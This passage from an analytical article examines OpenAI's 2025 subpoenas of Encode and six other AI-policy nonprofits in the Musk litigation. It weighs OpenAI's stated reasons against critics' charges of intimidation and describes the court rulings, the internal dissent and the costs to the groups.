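In late August OpenAI sought more evidence about Musk's bid, including from Meta. Musk's lawyers replied that he and xAI had already handed over their documents and that further discovery on the bid was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI's lawyers said their requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years", Malay Mail reported. They also argued that if Musk's side had mostly discussed the bid orally, as it said, OpenAI needed to question the people involved. Meta objected that it had not joined the bid and that OpenAI should seek any relevant messages from those who had, according to Fortune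 (2025).

According to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025), the magistrate judge blocked OpenAI for now from further discovery into Musk's buy offer, holding that discovery on the offer and any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg "must wait".

Field quotes a judge's critical explanation from the same month. The judge had earlier allowed discovery on Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI, but was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening".

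This supports Calvin's general point that a court thought OpenAI was asking for too much. But the restriction Koenig reports applied to the bid and to Meta, and there is no public report of a ruling on the subpoenas to Encode or Calvin. The restriction bears directly on request 9 of the subpoenas' nine requests, and on the parts of requests 2 and 3 that concern Meta. It did not settle whether OpenAI could have Encode's donor list or its papers on SB 53. It also came some weeks after the subpoenas, so OpenAI did not defy it by sending them.

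The order may still have weakened OpenAI's position, because both counterclaims depended on the bid. While the court was holding back discovery on the bid itself, OpenAI would have found it harder to justify searching a small nonprofit's files for evidence of a wider campaign.

### Encode's refusal

Encode objected in writing and handed over nothing. Calvin told Goldman that Encode's formal response said it would not provide documents because Musk did not fund it. In his thread, Calvin described an objection explaining why he and Encode would not provide their private communications.

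The absence of Musk funding fully answers request 4, but it does not justify withholding documents about SB 53 or OpenAI's structure. To withhold those, Encode needed to object on grounds of relevance, burden or privilege. Calvin's denials also leave a small part of requests 2 and 3 unanswered, because those requests covered FLI as well as Musk and Meta. Kwon's summary is consistent with a mixed response. He said that Calvin's lawyer "denied they had materials in some cases and refused to respond in other cases".

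Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon said that the lawyers on both sides had civil exchanges. Both statements can be true if the lawyers spoke before Encode sent its objection and OpenAI then did not pursue the matter.

Calvin overstated his case when he wrote that OpenAI "had no legal right to ask" for the information. Within the limits of Rule 45, lawyers may ask for more than a court would grant. He had a stronger basis for refusing to comply, because after Encode objected, OpenAI needed a court order to get anything.

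There is no public report of OpenAI filing a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order compliance. It could have filed one in the district where the subpoena required Encode or Calvin to produce the documents. In early September OpenAI did complain to a federal judge that two other outsiders, Zilis and Birchall, had not properly complied with their subpoenas, MLex (2025) reported, although both said they were making progress. By 10 October Kwon was treating the demand to Encode as finished, saying "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," though he complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

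Refusing still took legal work, which Encode found lawyers to do for free. Calvin told Field that this had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

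## OpenAI's defence, its critics and the other groups subpoenaed

OpenAI defended itself publicly in two posts on X by Kwon and in remarks by one of its lawyers, Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Newsom. Kwon and O'Leary both said the company wanted to know who was paying its critics.

### Kwon's case and the replies

In his first post, which thezvi reproduces, Kwon said that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI "for his own financial benefit". He wrote that Encode was one of the first outsiders to file in Musk's support and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd that an AI safety group would side with Musk, and he wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". O'Leary told the San Francisco Standard, in remarks that The Decoder quotes, that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really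 funding them". She suggested that their backers might hold stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars.

OpenAI had some grounds to wonder whether Musk was secretly funding Encode, since he had sued OpenAI and bid for its assets. Such funding would have mattered to any judge or legislator who thought Encode was independent.

But Encode's position is easy to explain without a hidden sponsor. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, replied to Kwon that skepticism about the conversion was "the majority position in the AI safety community". Encode had supported only one of the four orders Musk wanted, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had publicly backed its position. Michael Page, the former OpenAI employee and litigator, said that Encode and three other groups OpenAI had subpoenaed had all criticized Musk in public.

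Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" for a third party that inserts itself into a case. Page answered that Encode was never a party. It had filed an amicus brief on whether an injunction would serve the public, as nonprofits often do on policy questions, and he said it was "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He added sarcastically that Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief too, so her subpoena was presumably on its way. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, wrote that he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this.

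These are experienced people's impressions, not a count of cases, and Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on the *Not For Private Gain* letter. Kwon is right that a group that files an amicus brief can still be subpoenaed, but filing one doesn't make the group's files more relevant, so OpenAI still needed a reason connected to the claims in the case.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted that it had one. He told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the links looked so speculative. His doubt seems too strong, since even Page accepted that the counterclaims justified some questions to outsiders. Grimmelmann is more persuasive on cost. A small group has to pay lawyers whether it searches its records or fights the demand, and he suggested OpenAI could have shown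 good faith by offering to cover the fees.

In his second post, Kwon addressed the demand for "all" documents on SB 53. He said this was standard language, which the two sides' lawyers then negotiate and narrow. "Focusing on one word ignores the other hundreds", he wrote, and he said those other words made it clear that the concern was Musk.

Lawyers often ask for too much and settle for less, but the objection was to the subject of the request as well as the word "all". The request mentioned Musk only as an example, so a narrower version could still have been about Encode's lobbying. Kwon's first post makes his explanation harder to accept. He wrote that the matter was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53", but also that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53. Negotiation also favors the side with more lawyers. Grimmelmann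 said OpenAI's approach might suit litigation "between behemoths" but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

Lee suggested, more charitably, that OpenAI had hired lawyers who "use scorched-earth tactics all the time" and had not supervised them closely, though he wasn't sure this was any better. His explanation would account for the SB 53 request, which gained OpenAI little in court and lost it a good deal of goodwill. But Kwon had read the requests by October, and he defended them when he could have blamed the lawyers. This is better evidence of what OpenAI's leadership was willing to defend afterwards than of what they intended in August, since a company in the middle of a lawsuit rarely admits that its lawyers went too far.

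### Encode's funding

Page wrote that if OpenAI only wanted to know who funded Encode's effort in the Musk case, it "had only to read the amicus brief". But the brief's funding declaration does not identify Encode's donors. A donor who pays a lawyer's salary helps make a brief possible without paying for it specifically, so Kwon was right that Encode had not told the court everything about its money.

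Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode, and nothing made public contradicts him, but neither Goldman nor Field names any of the group's funders. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said the group respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed, and called any suggestion to the contrary "false and a distraction".

Encode could have weakened OpenAI's argument by publishing a list of donors, but it had no general duty to do so, and some donors might have objected. The public versions of American charities' annual returns usually leave out donors' names. Incomplete disclosure is therefore normal among nonprofits and is weak evidence that a rival company is backing one of them.

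OpenAI has not always met the standard of funding disclosure it was applying to Encode. It later pledged up to $10 million to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigned for age-verification rules in California. Da Costa reports in *OpenAI Secretly Funded Child Safety Coalition Pushing AI Age Laws* that nonprofit partners felt deceived when they learned where the money came from. The episode supports O'Leary's general point that companies sometimes pay for advocacy without saying so, but it also makes it harder to see the subpoenas as an effort to promote transparency.

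### The other six groups

By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, according to Field in The Verge and an NBC News report cited by Futurism. Encode is the only one of them known to have filed a brief in the case, so Kwon gave a broader reason for the other subpoenas in his second post. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organizations "ran campaigns backing his opposition" to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about funding and coordination.

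The Midas Project, a watchdog on AI companies, had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. It produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its nonprofit beginnings, and organized the August 2025 open letter that Encode joined. OpenAI subpoenaed the group for information on all its funding sources and for its documents on OpenAI's governance. Kwon published the subpoena and pointed out that it did not mention SB 53.

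Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk with "man I wish". The group's tax return showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, and Johnston told Field that if Musk was paying, he was being very thrifty. Johnston had more reason to worry about the rest of the demand, because *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and the records of the open letter contained private information about its signatories.

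Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) took part in the *Not For Private Gain* campaign. OpenAI asked it for documents on AB 501, a California bill that might have barred the restructuring, and SB 1047, another California bill, which Newsom had vetoed three months before OpenAI announced its plan. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, but that seems a poor reason to ask for everything a legal charity had written about it. OpenAI also demanded documents on its governance from Ekō, an international campaign group that had run an online campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Page said that neither group had filed a brief and that both had criticized Musk.

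The San Francisco Foundation is a large local grantmaker and unlikely to be a front for anyone. It had joined more than 50 organizations in petitioning California's attorney general to protect charitable assets that they valued at up to $300 billion, according to its *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI still subpoenaed the foundation for information about Musk and Meta, and for everything it had on OpenAI's structure and governance. OpenAI didn't have to take the foundation's word, but it could have asked for a signed declaration, which would have been much cheaper for everyone than a search of the foundation's files.

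Of the seven, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the clearest tie to Musk. He gave it $10 million in 2015 for research on AI safety and signed its 2023 moratorium letter, which featured in OpenAI's counterclaims, so OpenAI had a fair reason to ask FLI about him. But a gift made ten years earlier, before OpenAI existed, does not show that he was directing the institute's work in 2025. OpenAI subpoenaed FLI's president, Max Tegmark, in August and the institute itself on 2 October. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, described the subpoenas as "quite broad", like Encode's.

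OpenAI was most suspicious of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which had sponsored AB 501 and was too new to have disclosed its funding in tax documents. Assemblymember Diane Papan, the bill's author, drastically amended it in March 2025 and said she needed more time. O'Leary then wrote to CANI, saying that its positions "echo themes and language" in Musk's efforts and asking for a meeting and the names of its funders. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal aimed at its for-profit* (2025) quotes CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, as replying that Musk did not fund the group. She said its backers included the Harvard law professor Larry Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024.

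This did not satisfy OpenAI. In July it complained to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules, that CANI had broken those rules and had hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). One of its clues was that CANI's president, Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI called Gardner a "prop" who was hiding who its real opponent was.

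Kwon's original reason, that Encode had entered the lawsuit, explains the subpoena of at most one of the seven groups. All seven had criticised the restructuring. Critics of the subpoenas saw this as a sign of intimidation, but a company sincerely looking for Musk's hidden allies would also have started with groups that agreed with him. OpenAI also may not have subpoenaed every group that criticised it. The Tech Oversight Project, which released *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project, had not reported a subpoena by late October.

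The contents of the requests are better evidence than the choice of recipients. OpenAI did not need LASST's papers on SB 1047, or a foundation's plans for lobbying the attorney general, to find out whether Musk was paying them. Page thought this was either a "fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation", and that a fishing expedition would be less bad. That is probably also the more likely explanation, given how seriously OpenAI seems to have taken the Tesla Place clue. The difference may not have mattered much to the groups that received the subpoenas, since they needed lawyers either way.

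### Whether the evidence ever appeared

No public report describes an exhibit or witness at the 2026 trial that linked Musk to the advocacy of any of the seven groups. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes photos, corporate documents and emails going back to 2015. However, the trial was a poor test of OpenAI's theory because it centered on what OpenAI's founders had promised one another, and neither side had much reason to spend time on who funded Encode.

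In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to investigate "improper" and "anti-competitive" behavior by Musk and his associates. He accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against OpenAI, and cited a recent New Yorker article reporting that Musk had hired investigators to compile opposition research on Altman. If that report is right, OpenAI had reason to be wary of Musk in general. But *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, Lia Russell's account of the letter, mentions no advocacy groups. If OpenAI had found by then that Musk was paying some of its critics, the letter would have been an obvious place to say so.

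### Dissent from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's thread the day it appeared. His team promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Speaking for himself, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He took no position on SB 53. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but said there was plenty of public material to fight him with, and that OpenAI could not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

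Achiam compared the episode with what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis. In 2024 it emerged that the company had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, with their equity at risk if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, helped expose the practice, and OpenAI dropped it. Achiam called Kokotajlo "genuinely heroic" and said he had been reassured at the time by how quickly everyone moved to correct the mistake. He concluded that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy".

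The comparison is uncomfortable for OpenAI because it conceded the error in 2024, whereas in 2025 its chief strategy officer defended the subpoenas twice. Thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI throughout, wrote that he would have been about half as concerned if Altman had soon apologized and promised to stop.

Achiam kept his job at first. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, and Achiam became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left the company by August, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him among several departures from its safety and alignment teams. Neither report connects these changes to his criticism. The gap of several months and the new title make retaliation look less likely, but do not rule it out.

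Helen Toner gave the most balanced verdict of the former insiders, though she was not a neutral observer, having been on the board that tried to remove Altman in 2023. She praised OpenAI's work on monitoring its models' written reasoning and on system cards, the reports that describe a model's tests and risks. But she criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about such tactics. If he was right, the contrast Toner drew between OpenAI's safety work and its policy work may partly reflect how little the research staff saw of the legal and lobbying work.

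### Effects on the groups

Nobody has published the total cost of the subpoenas. Free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. That amount would be trivial to OpenAI, but the upper end of the range would have been a large part of the Midas Project's annual income. Johnston also found a lawyer and learned that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI had asked for.

After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance for The Midas Project, and every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he told Field, and he called this another way of constraining speech. The only evidence is his account, but it is plausible, because an insurer might worry that a rich company would target the group again even if the insurer thought the group had done nothing wrong.

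The subpoenas also troubled people who were not campaigning against OpenAI. Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, had served on the commission OpenAI set up to advise it on its charitable work. He called the subpoenas "distressing", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Other nonprofit leaders feared that the hints about Musk would damage their credibility. Bell complained that the subpoenas had drawn attention away from the restructuring.

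Any deterrent effect would be hard for outsiders to detect. The people with most to fear from requests like these were former employees who had spoken in confidence and donors who did not want OpenAI to know their names. If some of them stopped talking or donating, they would have had little reason to announce it.

In January 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of more than 60 organizations to which the San Francisco Foundation belongs, planned to press the OpenAI Foundation to diversify its assets. That July, two of its members, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, wrote in Fortune about OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, reminding investors that they would be buying into a company ultimately controlled by a charity (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026).

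The OpenAI Foundation has also given $450,000 to a member of this coalition, PICO California, a network of faith and community groups. The grant was part of a $40.5 million round announced in December 2025. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle that the grant put no limits on its advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. PICO is not among the seven groups known to have received subpoenas, and no similar dealings between OpenAI and Encode have become public.
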